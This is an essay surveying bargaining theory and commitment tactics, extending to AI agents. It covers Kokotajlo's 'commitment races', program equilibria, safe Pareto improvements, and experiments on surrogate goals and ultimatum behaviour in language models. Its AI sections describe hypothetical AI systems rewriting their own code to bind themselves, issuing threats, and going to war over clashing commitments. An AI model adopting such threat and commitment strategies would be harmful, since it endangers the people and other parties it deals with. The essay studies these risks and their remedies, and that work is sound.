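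Suppose Ann has demanded 80 and Ben 60, and backing down costs them both the same amount. Conceding would leave Ann with 40 and Ben with 20, minus that cost. If the cost turns out to be 30, Ben prefers an impasse to conceding but Ann prefers to concede, so he gets his 60. Because the smaller demand wins, each party wants to ask for slightly less than the other, until the two demands are compatible. Dutta proved that impasse cannot occur in this case. It also cannot occur when the two costs are independent, if high costs are likely enough. Ellingsen and Miettinen's result therefore depends on the assumption that asking for more does not make the other side less willing to give in.

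If the parties know from the start what it costs to revoke a demand, commitment affects only how they share the surplus. In *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic* (Muthoo, 1996), each party announces a demand, and its cost of revoking that demand grows the further it retreats. The game has a single equilibrium, and a party's share rises with its marginal cost of revoking, which is the extra cost of retreating slightly further.

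*Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency* (Dutta, 2012) uses a simpler procedure that makes the reason easier to see. After incompatible demands, each party either holds its position or accepts what the other has left it. Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing 100, each unit of retreat reduces Ann's payoff by 3 and Ben's by 1, and Ann demands 90. Ben could accept 10, but he does better by demanding 21. The demands then exceed the total by 11. Conceding would leave Ben with 10 − 11 = −1, which is worse than the 0 he would get from an impasse, so he will hold out. Ann would still have 79 − 33 = 46 after conceding, so she concedes. If she had demanded 80, any demand high enough to make Ben hold out would have made her prefer an impasse too. Her share can therefore be no more than 80.

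| Ann's cost per unit of retreat | Ben's cost per unit of retreat | Ann's share in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 33 to 67 |
| 3 | 1 | 60 to 80 |
| 30 | 10 | 73 to 76 |

As both costs grow, the shares approach the ratio of the costs, which is 75 to 25 in the last two rows. An excessive demand fails because it strengthens the opponent's commitment. The talks never break down in equilibrium even though retreat is costly, so the danger of breakdown in Crawford's model comes from the parties' uncertainty about who will be able to retreat.

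With more than two parties, the voting rule matters too. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* finds that there is always an equilibrium in which commitments waste some of the surplus if agreement must be unanimous, but no such equilibrium under majority rule. This is probably because a majority can leave out a member who has committed to an excessive demand, whereas under unanimity the others must satisfy that member or go without a deal.

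### An experiment with binding commitments

The models make different predictions about how aggressively people will use a commitment. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) tested this in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* with 288 students in Jena, Germany. Each pair divided 12 euros in whole-euro amounts. If they failed to agree, the proposer received 2 euros and the responder nothing, so the surplus from agreement was 10 euros. Each student kept the same role for 16 rounds and had a new partner every round.

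One group played an ordinary ultimatum game, in which the responder privately set the lowest offer she would accept. In another, the responder committed to a minimum, which the proposer saw before making an offer. In the last group, both players committed at the same time and then saw each other's commitments. Nobody could revoke a commitment.

If everyone cares only about money, the proposer should take all 12 euros in the ultimatum game. A responder who can commit to a minimum should demand 10 and get it. The same split is the most plausible prediction when both can commit. The proposer sees the responder's minimum before making her offer and can keep whatever is left, so committing herself would only add a risk of impasse.

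The responders were far more moderate. Most of them committed to about half of the 12 euros, and none demanded 10. Yet in the ultimatum game, where proposers had the same kind of power, seven proposers asked for 10 euros or more on 39 occasions. When both sides could commit, the proposers also committed, although they had no selfish reason to. By the last rounds, nearly every commitment on either side was for 5 or 6 euros, and almost no pair made incompatible demands.

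Commitment also made agreement more likely. When only the responder could commit, the estimated chance of a deal in the final round was 21 percentage points higher than in the ultimatum game, and it was 26 points higher when both could. Responders earned more than in the ultimatum game, while proposers' final earnings did not differ significantly, so the responders' gain came mainly from deals that would otherwise have failed. The power to commit did not put responders ahead of proposers. Chlaß and Miettinen write in their conclusion that responders earned more than proposers when only responders could commit, but their detailed results show no significant difference.

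A general taste for fairness does not explain why people were greedier as proposers than as committed responders. Chlaß and Miettinen suggest that people reward an opponent who leaves them reasonable options and punish one who removes them, or that they care about having equal freedom to choose. Some of the extra agreements may also have occurred because the proposer could see what the responder had committed to, whereas in the ultimatum game she had to guess what the responder would accept.

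This is good evidence that two-sided commitment need not lead to impasse, but the conditions favoured agreement. The even split was obvious, commitments were free and always held, and the players had many rounds to learn. Crawford's case, in which each side gambles that only its own commitment will hold, did not arise. Chlaß and Miettinen also describe a less reassuring experiment by Chen and colleagues (2024), in which responders chose both a demand and a penalty for backing down from it. Knowing whether the proposer had already committed made no difference to their commitments, so the risk of incompatible demands did not seem to restrain them.

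### Commitment races between AI systems

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) considers advanced AI systems that might bind themselves long before they meet, unlike students in a laboratory, who know they are about to bargain with each other. The argument concerns agents that judge every action only by its expected consequences. Such an agent will threaten anyone it expects to give in, and it will itself give in to a credible threat, however unfair, unless it fears for its reputation. Whoever commits first therefore gains a great deal, so each agent has a reason to bind itself before it has thought carefully or found out what others have done.

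Which agent commits first depends on what each knew of the other's commitment when it made its own, not on clock time. Suppose commitments to 70 always hold. If Ann knows that Ben will look at her position before choosing his, she commits, and he gets 30. If she knows that he has already committed without looking, she gets 30. Ben is better off not looking, like Schelling's negotiator who cannot receive messages, but so is Ann, and if neither looks, both may end up with nothing.

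Kokotajlo thinks the pressure to commit first is greatest when agents can predict each other's reasoning without communicating. Bluffing is then impossible, and an agent that keeps thinking may discover another agent's commitment and have to yield to it.

In his main example, two AI systems each resolve to punish bullies severely. One regards any demand above Nash's solution as bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the highest utility it could hope for. Years later they meet, find that their standards conflict, and go to war. Even a small difference between standards would be enough to cause a conflict. In the earlier example where Ben dislikes gambles, Nash's solution gives Ann 67, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives her 62 and him 38. If Ann and Ben have each committed to the share they think fair, 67 for her and 38 for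 him, their demands add up to 105.

One objection is that an intelligent agent would foresee this and choose a better commitment. Kokotajlo replies that the agent is under pressure to commit before it has done the necessary thinking. The two-sided example also weakens the objection, because Ann and Ben understand their game perfectly and still both try to commit when *q* is 0.3. Greater intelligence would not help them unless it gave them some way to change the game.

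Another objection is that ruinous threats and fights are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo answers that people can seldom bind themselves for life, whereas an AI system might do so by altering its own code. Some systems might also be so hard to retaliate against that a bad reputation would not deter them. This reply assumes that others could verify the altered code and that AI agents would keep their commitments.

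Kokotajlo also considers whether an agent so easily rushed into commitments would fall for every other "act now, before it is too late" argument, and so be too foolish to do much harm. He hopes so but would not rely on it. He is not certain that commitment races are a serious problem, and he supports his case with reasoning and examples, not experiments.

A more damaging rebuttal is that committing early helps only if the other side yields, and it may not. If Ann knows that Ben will reject anything under 50, however early she makes her demand, she gains nothing by racing to commit first. Many people behave like Ben, as some of the proposers in Gneezy and colleagues' experiment did. Kokotajlo's agents yield because he defines them as indifferent to the past, so his argument does not apply to every agent that pursues its goals intelligently. An AI developer could, for example, build one that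 refuses to reward threats.

That would remove much of the incentive to race, but it would not prevent the war in his example, where both systems had adopted such a policy. Refusing to be exploited is itself a commitment, and it is safe only if the two sides have compatible ideas of what counts as exploitation. The students in Jena could settle on half of 12 euros, but two AI systems with different goals, and different beliefs about what each stands to lose, might have no equally obvious division.

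The agents could instead make their commitments depend on what the other side has committed to, or agree that no commitment becomes binding until after a waiting period. During that period, each would see the other's demand and could withdraw its own. Ann and Ben would then find out that they had both demanded 70 before either demand became binding. But each would want the other to withdraw, so the protocol would also need a rule for who must decide first.

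## Conditional commitments as a remedy

When Ann and Ben both bind themselves to demand 70, the talks fail because neither demand depends on the other. A *conditional commitment* is a binding policy whose demands depend on the other side's policy. It can stay firm against an opponent that tries to exploit it and still settle with one that does not. On this view, AI agents should make better commitments rather than fewer.

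### Programs that read each other

In a *program game*, each player submits a computer program instead of choosing a move. Each program reads the other's code and then makes its player's move. The economist Preston McAfee described the best-known example in 1984, and the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz built a general theory of such programs in 2004. The example takes one line:

*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

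Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, and that if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so two players who simply choose moves both defect and get 2. If both instead submit McAfee's program, they get 3 each. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 2. Neither can gain by changing programs, so the pair is a *program equilibrium*.

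This equilibrium is fragile because an extra space in one copy makes both programs defect. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a sturdier program. It cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5%. Otherwise it simulates the other program's response to it and copies that response. The 5% chance keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever. They always cooperate, even if different people wrote them differently, while a program that always defects gets only 2.15 on average against one of them. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2025) extends the method to many more outcomes. It also proves that simulation cannot reach every outcome Tennenholtz's programs can, unless the programs share a source of random numbers.

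The same trick works in Ann and Ben's game of chicken, where each can hold out for 70 or settle. If both submit a program that settles with an exact copy of itself and holds out against everything else, they get 50 each, and a party that submits something different gets at most 30. But it is also an equilibrium for both to submit a program that gives Ann 60 and Ben 40 when both submit it. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any outcome that gives each side at least what it could secure alone. This solves the prisoner's dilemma, where both players would agree to cooperate and only need assurance that the other will too. Ann and Ben, however, would still disagree about which program to submit, because each prefers a different one.

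Conditional programs can therefore be incompatible, just as rigid demands can. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, give the example of two AI assistants that must agree on a time for their principals to meet. The first slot is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, the second slot reverses these values, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, the principals don't meet and neither gains anything. Suppose each side thinks that the other's program will probably ask for its own favourite slot but give way to a program that always insists. Each side's best reply is then a program that always insists on its own favourite. Both sides submit one, so their beliefs about each other turn out to be wrong and the principals don't meet.

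### Refusing unfair offers some of the time

A party might instead look for a policy that does well without any agreement on a common program. Suppose Ann makes an ultimatum and Ben considers an even split fair. If he accepts any offer, people who know this will offer him very little. If he refuses every offer under 50%, he gets no deal with someone who sincerely thinks 49.9% is fair.

According to *Ultimatum Game*, a wiki page on decision theory, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested a rule between these extremes. Ben always accepts a fair offer, and he accepts an unfair one just rarely enough that Ann gains nothing by making it. If she demands 70, he accepts slightly less than 50/70 of the time, or about 71%. Her demand is then worth slightly less than 50 to her on average, so she would do better to offer an even split.

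| Ann keeps | Ben accepts slightly less than | Ann's average, just under | Ben's average, just under |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 83% | 50 | 33 |
| 70 | 71% | 50 | 21 |
| 80 | 63% | 50 | 13 |
| 90 | 56% | 50 | 6 |

Ben loses more than Ann does when she makes an unfair offer, but he only needs to remove her reason for making it, not equalise their losses. A proposer can use the same rule. If a machine refuses anything under 90, Ann should offer it 90 no more than about 55% of the time, so that nobody profits from building such machines.

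How often Ben should refuse depends on whom else Ann might meet. If he accepts a demand of 70 in 70% of cases, the demand is worth 49 to her. If she cannot tell him apart from people who would accept it 90% of the time, the demand is worth 63 whenever she meets one of them. Once they make up more than one in 14 of her possible opponents, she gains by demanding 70 from everybody. Ben then has to refuse more often to deter her.

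The rule also has to be binding, or at least predictable, because an ordinary threat to refuse 30 is not credible. Yudkowsky answers that a rational agent should choose its policy by considering how others will respond when they predict it, and should then follow that policy even after a poor offer. Many decision theorists would dispute that, and *Ultimatum Game* acknowledges that nobody has derived the rule from a formal theory of this kind. An AI agent whose opponent can read its code would not need the theory, because the code would bind it.

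### When the two sides disagree about fairness

Kokotajlo's two AI systems went to war because one thought Ann deserved 67 and the other thought Ben deserved 38, which would leave 62 for Ann. Under Yudkowsky's rule, if Ann proposes to keep 67, Ben accepts about 93% of the time, and the talks fail the other 7%.

The risk of failure rises quickly as the disagreement grows. If Ann sincerely believes that she deserves 70 and Ben believes in an even split, the talks fail 29% of the time, just as they would if she were greedy. Ben cannot make an exception for honest disagreement, because greedy people would then claim to disagree honestly.

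In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky suggests replacing the risk of failure with a range of poorer deals. A party may accept a bargain it considers unfair, but only if the other side also does worse than it would have under a fair one. Each side draws up a list that starts with the deal it considers fair. Every later deal is worse for that side and slightly worse for the other side too, as in (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98). The two sides settle where their lists meet, which should be better for both than no deal unless one of them has a very strange idea of fairness.

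Stuart Armstrong replied with a simpler version, in which each party receives the share that the other considers fair for it. With Kokotajlo's two standards, Ann gets 62 and Ben gets 33, so only 5 of the 100 is wasted. If Ann thinks she should get 70 and Ben 30, while Ben thinks an even split is fair, she gets 50 and he gets 30, and 20 is wasted. Neither can gain by exaggerating, because a party's own claim affects only what the other receives.

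That is also the weakness of Armstrong's version. If Ann's claim doesn't affect her own payoff, she can reduce Ben's share, or threaten to, without losing anything. Yudkowsky's lists avoid this by slightly lowering a player's payoff for every step they take towards a more selfish standard of fairness. As several people pointed out in the discussion, the two proposals converge as that penalty shrinks to zero. A small penalty seems worthwhile because it gives even a spiteful opponent a reason to be moderate.

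A more serious difficulty is that these procedures work only if both sides adopt them. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, describes an agent confident that its opponent will back down. If the agent joined the procedure, the opponent would know that a clash had become less harmful and might demand more, so the agent stays out. The opponent could promise not to raise its demands, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded if the agent had stayed out, which is much harder to check than an ordinary promise.

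### Changing what happens when bargaining fails

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) avoid the question of fairness by leaving the bargaining as it was and changing what happens when it goes badly. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change in how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off however the original bargaining would have gone, so the parties do not need to estimate how it is likely to go.

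In an example from Oesterheld and Conitzer, two countries discover oil in the desert between them, and each sends a representative to negotiate. If both representatives insist on annexing the desert and back the claim with an army, the countries go to war. The countries could tell their representatives to leave the armies at home but bargain as if incompatible claims still meant war. The representatives would then make the same demands they would have made with armies, but if the demands clashed, the countries would have a dispute without a war.

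The negotiators must be instructed to bargain as if nothing had changed, because in Ann and Ben's game of chicken, making failure less painful made it more frequent. The next table adds a case in which each of them gets 20 after a failure but the negotiators ignore this payoff.

| After a failure | How often the talks fail | Average payoff for each |
|---|---|---|
| Both get nothing | 16% | 42 |
| Both get 20, and the negotiators take this into account | 44% | 36.7 |
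| Both get 20, but the negotiators act as if they would get nothing | 16% | 45.2 |

The 20 therefore helps Ann and Ben only if it has no effect on how their representatives bargain.

Finding such an improvement can be difficult in large games. Oesterheld and Conitzer showed that the problem is NP-complete under some assumptions about how representatives play, which means that no known method solves all large cases quickly. This difficulty does not arise in the simple examples here.

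### Renegotiation programs

DiGiovanni and colleagues build safe Pareto improvements out of programs that read each other's code. Each party starts with a default program, which is whatever it would have submitted anyway, and adds a routine around it. The resulting *renegotiation program* works as follows:

1. It checks whether the other program also has a renegotiation routine. If not, it runs its default program as usual.
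2. If both have one, it works out what the two default programs would do against each other.
3. If that outcome is wasteful, each routine names an outcome that is at least as good for both parties.
4. If the two routines name the same outcome, both programs carry it out. Otherwise, they do what their defaults would have done.

In the scheduling example, each principal's default is to insist on their favourite slot, and the routines can replace the missed meeting with one in the third slot. Each principal then gets 1 instead of nothing, and neither has had to give up trying for 3.

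But Ann and Ben may want to replace the same failure with different outcomes. Ann would prefer a 70 to 30 split in her favour and Ben the reverse, so the original dispute could start again in step 3. DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this by letting each program name a set of acceptable outcomes, which may depend on the other program's set. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule picks an outcome from the overlap, chosen so that no other outcome there is better for both programs.

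The guarantee they prove concerns each party's lowest payoff in any *efficient* outcome, one that no other outcome improves on for both. In Ann and Ben's game, the efficient outcomes are 70 to 30, 50 to 50 and 30 to 70, so the lowest payoff is 30 for each. Suppose both programs would hold out, leaving Ann and Ben with nothing. Ann can add to her set every outcome that gives Ben exactly 30 and her anything from 30 to 70. These additions offer Ben no more than he would get by conceding completely, so they give him no reason to bargain harder. If Ben adds the corresponding outcomes for himself, the two sets overlap at 30 each.

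DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, each party likes its program at least as well with these additions as without them. If both make the additions, neither ends up with less than it would have got by giving in entirely. They also show that no stronger guarantee is possible, because there are always beliefs under which the parties get no more than this minimum. In those cases Ann and Ben would still waste 40 of the 100, rather than all of it.

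The value of the guarantee depends on the game. If Ann and Ben can demand any share of the 100, one efficient outcome gives everything to Ann and another gives everything to Ben. The guaranteed minimum for each is then zero, which is what they would get from an ordinary impasse anyway. The guarantee matters most when failure is worse than surrender, as in a war.

It also rests on several assumptions:

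- The programs can read each other's code exactly, and both parties know all the payoffs.
- The parties submit their programs at the same time, and both take part.
- A party that is indifferent between renegotiating and not renegotiating chooses to renegotiate.
- Each party is certain that the other's program will not punish it for having a renegotiation routine, or for adding the outcomes described above.

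The result depends mostly on the last assumption. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that such a punishment would not benefit the other party, which is reasonable but not certain. However, they do not assume, as most theories of bargaining do, that the parties predict each other correctly. The result therefore holds even for parties that are badly mistaken about what the other will demand, which are the parties most likely to need it.

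*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, also warns that people who expect an improvement may choose higher demands in the first place, even if it leaves existing demands alone, much as insured drivers may take less care. Ann and Ben would then be back in the middle row of the table above, with more failures and lower payoffs. Anyone who foresees this will take part only if the other side's demands don't depend on the arrangement. The agenda gives two versions of this condition. The first requires a party to make the same demands whether or not the other side takes part, and the second requires the same demands whatever the party expected the other side to do. The agenda leaves open which version a sensible opponent would insist on.

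### Surrogate goals

A *surrogate goal* is an extra goal that a principal gives an agent so that threats target something the principal does not care about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post in 2017.

Suppose Ben has an AI agent that runs his shop, and Ann threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking the shop unless it leaves the local market. Leaving would cost Ben $300, the advertisements would cost him $500, and his agent gives in to such threats 40% of the time. Ann's threat costs him $420 on average. Now suppose he makes his agent care as much about Ann burning $100 of her own money as it does about the advertisements. Ann can then threaten to burn the money instead. This threat costs her the same to carry out and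 works just as often, but Ben loses nothing when it fails, so his average loss falls to $120.

Ann is no worse off, so she has no reason to resist the change. She would have one if Ben's agent committed itself never to give in. Ben also doesn't have to judge who has the stronger bargaining position, as he would if he offered Ann money to leave him alone. But Ann must believe that his agent cares about burned money, and she needs a reason to switch threats. If both threats cost her the same and work equally well, she may as well go on threatening advertisements. Ben could give her a reason by making his agent slightly less likely to yield to the original threat, or by choosing a surrogate that costs her slightly less to carry out.

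A surrogate goal may also reduce the temptation to raise demands, because an agent that truly dislikes burned money has as much to fear from a clash as before. The CLR agenda points out that this works only if the agent receives the goal before anyone sets its demands. If Ben sets the demands first, knowing that the threats can no longer hurt him, he may well set them higher.

### A test with language models

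In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can adopt a surrogate goal. They wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory. The ordinary threat is to spread damaging rumours, and the surrogate threat is to burn the same amount of the company's own money. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas.

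A model with a perfect surrogate goal would give in to the surrogate threat exactly as often as the original model gave in to the ordinary one. Oesterheld and colleagues estimated these rates by asking each model for 20 answers per scenario, and compared four methods:

- **A simple prompt** explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning** trained the model further on examples, so that it answered surrogate threats as it had answered ordinary ones.
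- **A three-step procedure** asked the model whether a scenario contained a surrogate threat, had it rewrite any such threat as an ordinary one, and then asked it to respond to the rewritten version. Each step took place in a separate conversation, so the model that responded never saw the surrogate threat.
- **A three-step procedure with fine-tuning** used a specially trained model for the rewriting.

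Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour best, and the three-step procedure was nearly as close. The simple prompt did much worse and changed how models responded to ordinary threats, while the other methods barely affected those responses. Fine-tuning worked better when a model was trained on its own earlier answers than on answers from the stronger GPT-4.

A surrogate goal could do harm if the agent pursued it when nobody was making a threat, for example by campaigning against an artist who burns banknotes. To check for this, Oesterheld and colleagues used 1,216 other scenarios in which money might burn. The three-step procedure changed the models' choices by at most 1% to 5%, depending on the model. The simple prompt changed them by slightly more than 5% when the model could reason before answering and by more than 10% when it could not. Fine-tuning changed them by about 9%. On tests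 of general ability, only the simple prompt carried much risk of a large loss. It made Claude 3 Opus considerably worse, mostly because the model refused more questions, but did not affect GPT-4. Given these side effects, Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step procedure.

These results are encouraging, but the task was limited. The models could only give in or refuse, and every surrogate threat had an obvious ordinary counterpart. In a real dispute, a business might answer hostile advertisements with its own, and it is unclear what the equivalent reply to burned money would be. The experiment also had no live opponent, so it could not test whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal and switch to threatening it.

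Oesterheld and colleagues also had to adjust the models' ordinary behaviour. In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat, which would have made the test trivial, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers rewrote the instructions until the responses varied and made more sense, so the results provide little evidence about how models respond to threats without such guidance.

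The paper dates from April 2026, but it tests versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 from 2023 and 2024. Only GPT-3.5 was fine-tuned, in April 2024. GPT-3.5 also refused to rewrite so many threats that its three-step results cover only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Current models follow complicated instructions far better, so the simple prompt may no longer perform poorly. The three-step procedure's advantage is more likely to last because it comes from hiding the surrogate threat from the responding model, which would help a stronger model too.

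### Why capable agents might still clash

DiGiovanni argues in *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) that even very capable AI agents could enter talks with incompatible demands, although one might expect agents that can make and prove any conditional commitment to avoid this. In the model, two agents go through a period before the talks in which each can commit itself to part or all of a program. Each can also choose whether to find out what the other has committed to.

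If Ben reads Ann's program before choosing his own, he can avoid a clash by asking for whatever she has left him. But Ann can foresee this and write her program to demand more from anyone who looks first, since a person who looks is probably willing to adapt. If she demands 70 from a Ben who looks, he gets 30. If he commits to 50 without looking, he gets 50 when the demands are compatible and nothing when they clash. Not looking is therefore better for him if he thinks the chance of a clash is below 40%. If a clash would also cost him 200, that threshold falls to 8%, so the prospect of a disastrous failure weakens his incentive to commit without looking but does not remove it.

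Ben might instead submit a program that makes a firm demand and lowers it only if the two demands are incompatible. Ann can exploit this too, by writing her program to demand more from any program that does this. Renegotiation programs are less vulnerable because they offer an improvement only if the other side has made the same demands it would have made of the default program. An opponent that raises its demands therefore loses the offer. A renegotiation program also need not lower its own demand, since there may be another outcome that both sides prefer to conflict.

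One objection is that rational agents should have *well-calibrated* beliefs, meaning that events they consider 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. Ann and Ben could learn what to expect by studying each other's past behaviour. DiGiovanni replies that the past may be a poor guide to a new dispute with much higher stakes. Ben's earlier choices also depended on what he then believed about other people's strategies, and he has kept revising those beliefs. Several forecasts of his next choice could fit the same record equally well. An agent may even prefer not to improve its forecast, because learning about the other's demands could lead it to give way.

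Another objection is that agents can predict each other by examining their own reasoning. If Ann and Ben reason in the same way, each can expect the other to reach the same conclusion, and both will choose a fair demand. DiGiovanni doubts that all capable agents would be so similar. Two agents may accept the same theory of rational choice but describe the problem differently, notice different evidence or take different shortcuts. He thinks rational agents more likely fall into several groups, and that only members of the same group can predict one another this accurately. Greater ability would not necessarily make the groups reason alike, because the best way to bargain depends on whom an agent expects to meet, and different agents will have met different opponents.

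These replies show that capable agents could clash, but not how often they would. In his 2023 article, DiGiovanni expects capable agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, because aggressive demands are risky and more opponents will accept a fair one. He disagrees with people who regard the problem as already solved. Yudkowsky's rule, for example, gives Ann a reason to be fair only if she knows that Ben follows it when she chooses her demand. If she commits to 70 without finding out, Ben's refusals come too late to influence her, and 29% of their talks fail.

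### How one side could check the other's commitment

Each of these remedies requires a party to know what the other's agent will do. If the agent is a one-line program, the party can read it. But a language model's behaviour depends on billions of numerical settings that nobody can read this way, and its owner could show the other side one version and run another.

Special hardware can help with the substitution problem. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) describes *trusted execution environments*, protected areas of a processor that the rest of the computer cannot read or alter. The hardware produces cryptographic proof that a particular program is running inside, a process called remote attestation. On one recent generation of Nvidia's AI chips, the protection slows the work by no more than 7%. Researchers have shown, however, that attackers can extract secrets by observing,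 for example, the timing of a processor's operations or its patterns of memory use.

The same hardware could let an agent prove that it has forgotten something. Two parties could tell their agents what a deal is worth to them, let the agents look for terms, and have the hardware delete everything if they find none. This might prevent some failures caused by private information, because revealing a weak position would no longer be dangerous in later talks.

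But even with proof that a certain model is running, the other side does not know how that model will bargain. DiGiovanni suggests that *interpretability* tools, which researchers use to study a model's internal workings, might eventually reveal its commitments. He also suggests putting the renegotiation routine in ordinary code around the model. This seems more practical for now, because the other side could read the code even if it could not understand the model. Oesterheld and colleagues' three-step procedure already has this structure, although the other side would still have to trust the model to recognise surrogate threats and rewrite them accurately.

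Some commitments would remain hard to check even with readable code. An agent trying to show that it has not looked at the other side's program would have to account for every way it could have learned about that program. Showing that it has not raised its demands because of a safe Pareto improvement would require showing what it would have demanded without one. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study weaker requirements, including commitments that the other side can verify only after the game. They also consider parties that can credibly reveal how they would have played by default and can therefore commit to act on that information. The problem of deciding whether a safe Pareto improvement exists can be solved efficiently in some of these settings but is computationally hard in others.

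## Do people and language models yield to ultimatums and deadlines?

Under Yudkowsky's rule, Ben sometimes refuses an unfair last offer, although every refusal costs him money. Backward induction predicts that he will accept anything better than his disagreement payoff. Much of the case for a final end to the talks depends on that prediction, because the parties can settle early on the terms of the last offer only if both expect that offer to be accepted.

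When talks end without a deal, a party may have refused on principle, preferring nothing to terms it considered unfair. It may have held out because it expected a better offer. Or it may not have noticed that time was running out. The remedies differ, since a clock helps a negotiator who has lost track of time but not one who considers the offer unfair.

### Last offers between people

In the original ultimatum experiment, 21 pairs of players divided sums of up to 10 German marks (Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze, 1982, *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*). According to Falk's lecture slides *Experimental and behavioral economics*, proposers offered 37% on average, and seven of the 21 offered half. A week later, when the players knew the game, the average offer was 32% and only two proposers offered half. Responders refused five of those 21 offers.

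Later experiments gave similar results. Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen (2004), in *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments*, pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40% of the total on average and responders refused 16% of offers. But most responders refuse offers of 20% or less, according to *Social preferences across different populations*, a later review of such experiments.

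These refusals make generosity profitable. If Ann offers Ben 20 out of 100 and he refuses more than half the time, she earns less than 40 on average. She would earn 50 from an even split that he always accepts. Offering 40 earns her more than that only if he accepts more than 83% of the time. Since responders accepted 84% of all offers in the pooled experiments, proposers who kept 60 probably gained little by asking for more than half.

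Yudkowsky's rule uses the same arithmetic. Under the rule, Ben accepts slightly less than 63% of the time when Ann demands 80. Most people accept such a demand less often than that, so they refuse more often than is needed to deter it, without binding themselves in advance or knowing the theory.

Refusing an ultimatum can't win a better offer, and the basic game has no time pressure, so these refusals are good evidence that people refuse on principle. But acting on principle cost them little, since a responder who refused a third of 10 marks gave up only slightly more than 3 marks to punish the proposer.

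Earlier experiments had found that larger sums made little difference to refusals. The effect is hard to test because proposers make few low offers, so responders have few chances to refuse them. In *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (2011), Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues designed an experiment that produced many low offers and used much larger sums. Responders were less likely to refuse the same percentage of the money when more was at stake, and Andersen and colleagues report that refusals approached zero as the stakes rose.

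People will therefore give up money to refuse an unfair offer, but only up to a point. A negotiator with a fortune at stake may accept terms that a student would refuse over 10 marks. This supports the predictions of backward induction for large deals between individuals. It is weaker evidence about unions or governments, whose leaders may lose their jobs if they accept humiliating terms.

Some experimenters ask responders to name in advance the lowest offer they would take. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that responders are less willing to accept an offer under this method than when they react to an actual one.

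Time pressure can also make people refuse offers. In a 2003 experiment by the economists Matthias Sutter, Martin Kocher and Sabine Strauss, responders under time pressure refused about 60% of offers, compared with 20% without it. The difference disappeared when people played repeatedly. So a proposer who adds a tight deadline to an ultimatum may provoke a refusal, at least from someone new to the situation.

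### Last offers from and to language models

Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, tested six language models on the ultimatum game, with sums of $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000. As proposer, a model stated how to split the sum. As responder, it named the lowest share worth accepting. The model either played for itself or advised a person, and the other player was either a person or another AI model. Araujo and Uhlig asked each version of the question at least 50 times, in a new conversation each time.

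| Model | Average offer | Average lowest acceptable share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 (32B) | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral (7B) | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 67.9% | 36.3% |

The figures in brackets give each model's size in billions of parameters, the numerical settings that training adjusts. OpenAI does not publish the size of GPT-5 mini.

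Four of the six models would, on average, accept a fifth of the sum, which most people refuse, so these models yield to ultimatums more readily than people do. GPT-5 mini behaves almost exactly as backward induction predicts. The other two, Mistral and the smaller Llama, insist on more than most people would.

GPT-5 mini's average offer of 7.5% is lower than the average minimum of every other model in the table, so they would probably reject many of its offers. When it advised a person with $10 to divide with another person, it recommended offering about 3.5%. If people refuse anything under 25%, as Araujo and Uhlig assume, its advice to people making offers to other people would cost them about 92% of what they could have earned.

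A model's offers can depend heavily on whom it is playing for. With $10 to divide, the larger Llama model offered another AI model about 92% when it played for itself, but about 20% when it advised a person. A company that tested the model by letting it play for itself would learn little about how it would bargain for the company.

The models responded differently to higher stakes. Four offered smaller shares as the sum grew, and the smaller Llama's offers fell by 13 percentage points with each tenfold increase. Gemma's offers rose and GPT-5 mini's hardly changed. As responders, DeepSeek, Gemma and the smaller Llama accepted smaller shares when the sum was larger, as people do, while the larger Llama required a slightly larger share.

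The models usually explained generous offers as a way to avoid refusal. Mistral told one proposer to keep $1 of $10 and offer $9. That is more than the proposer needs to offer. If no responder insists on more than half, offering $9 instead of $5 costs the proposer $4 without making acceptance more likely.

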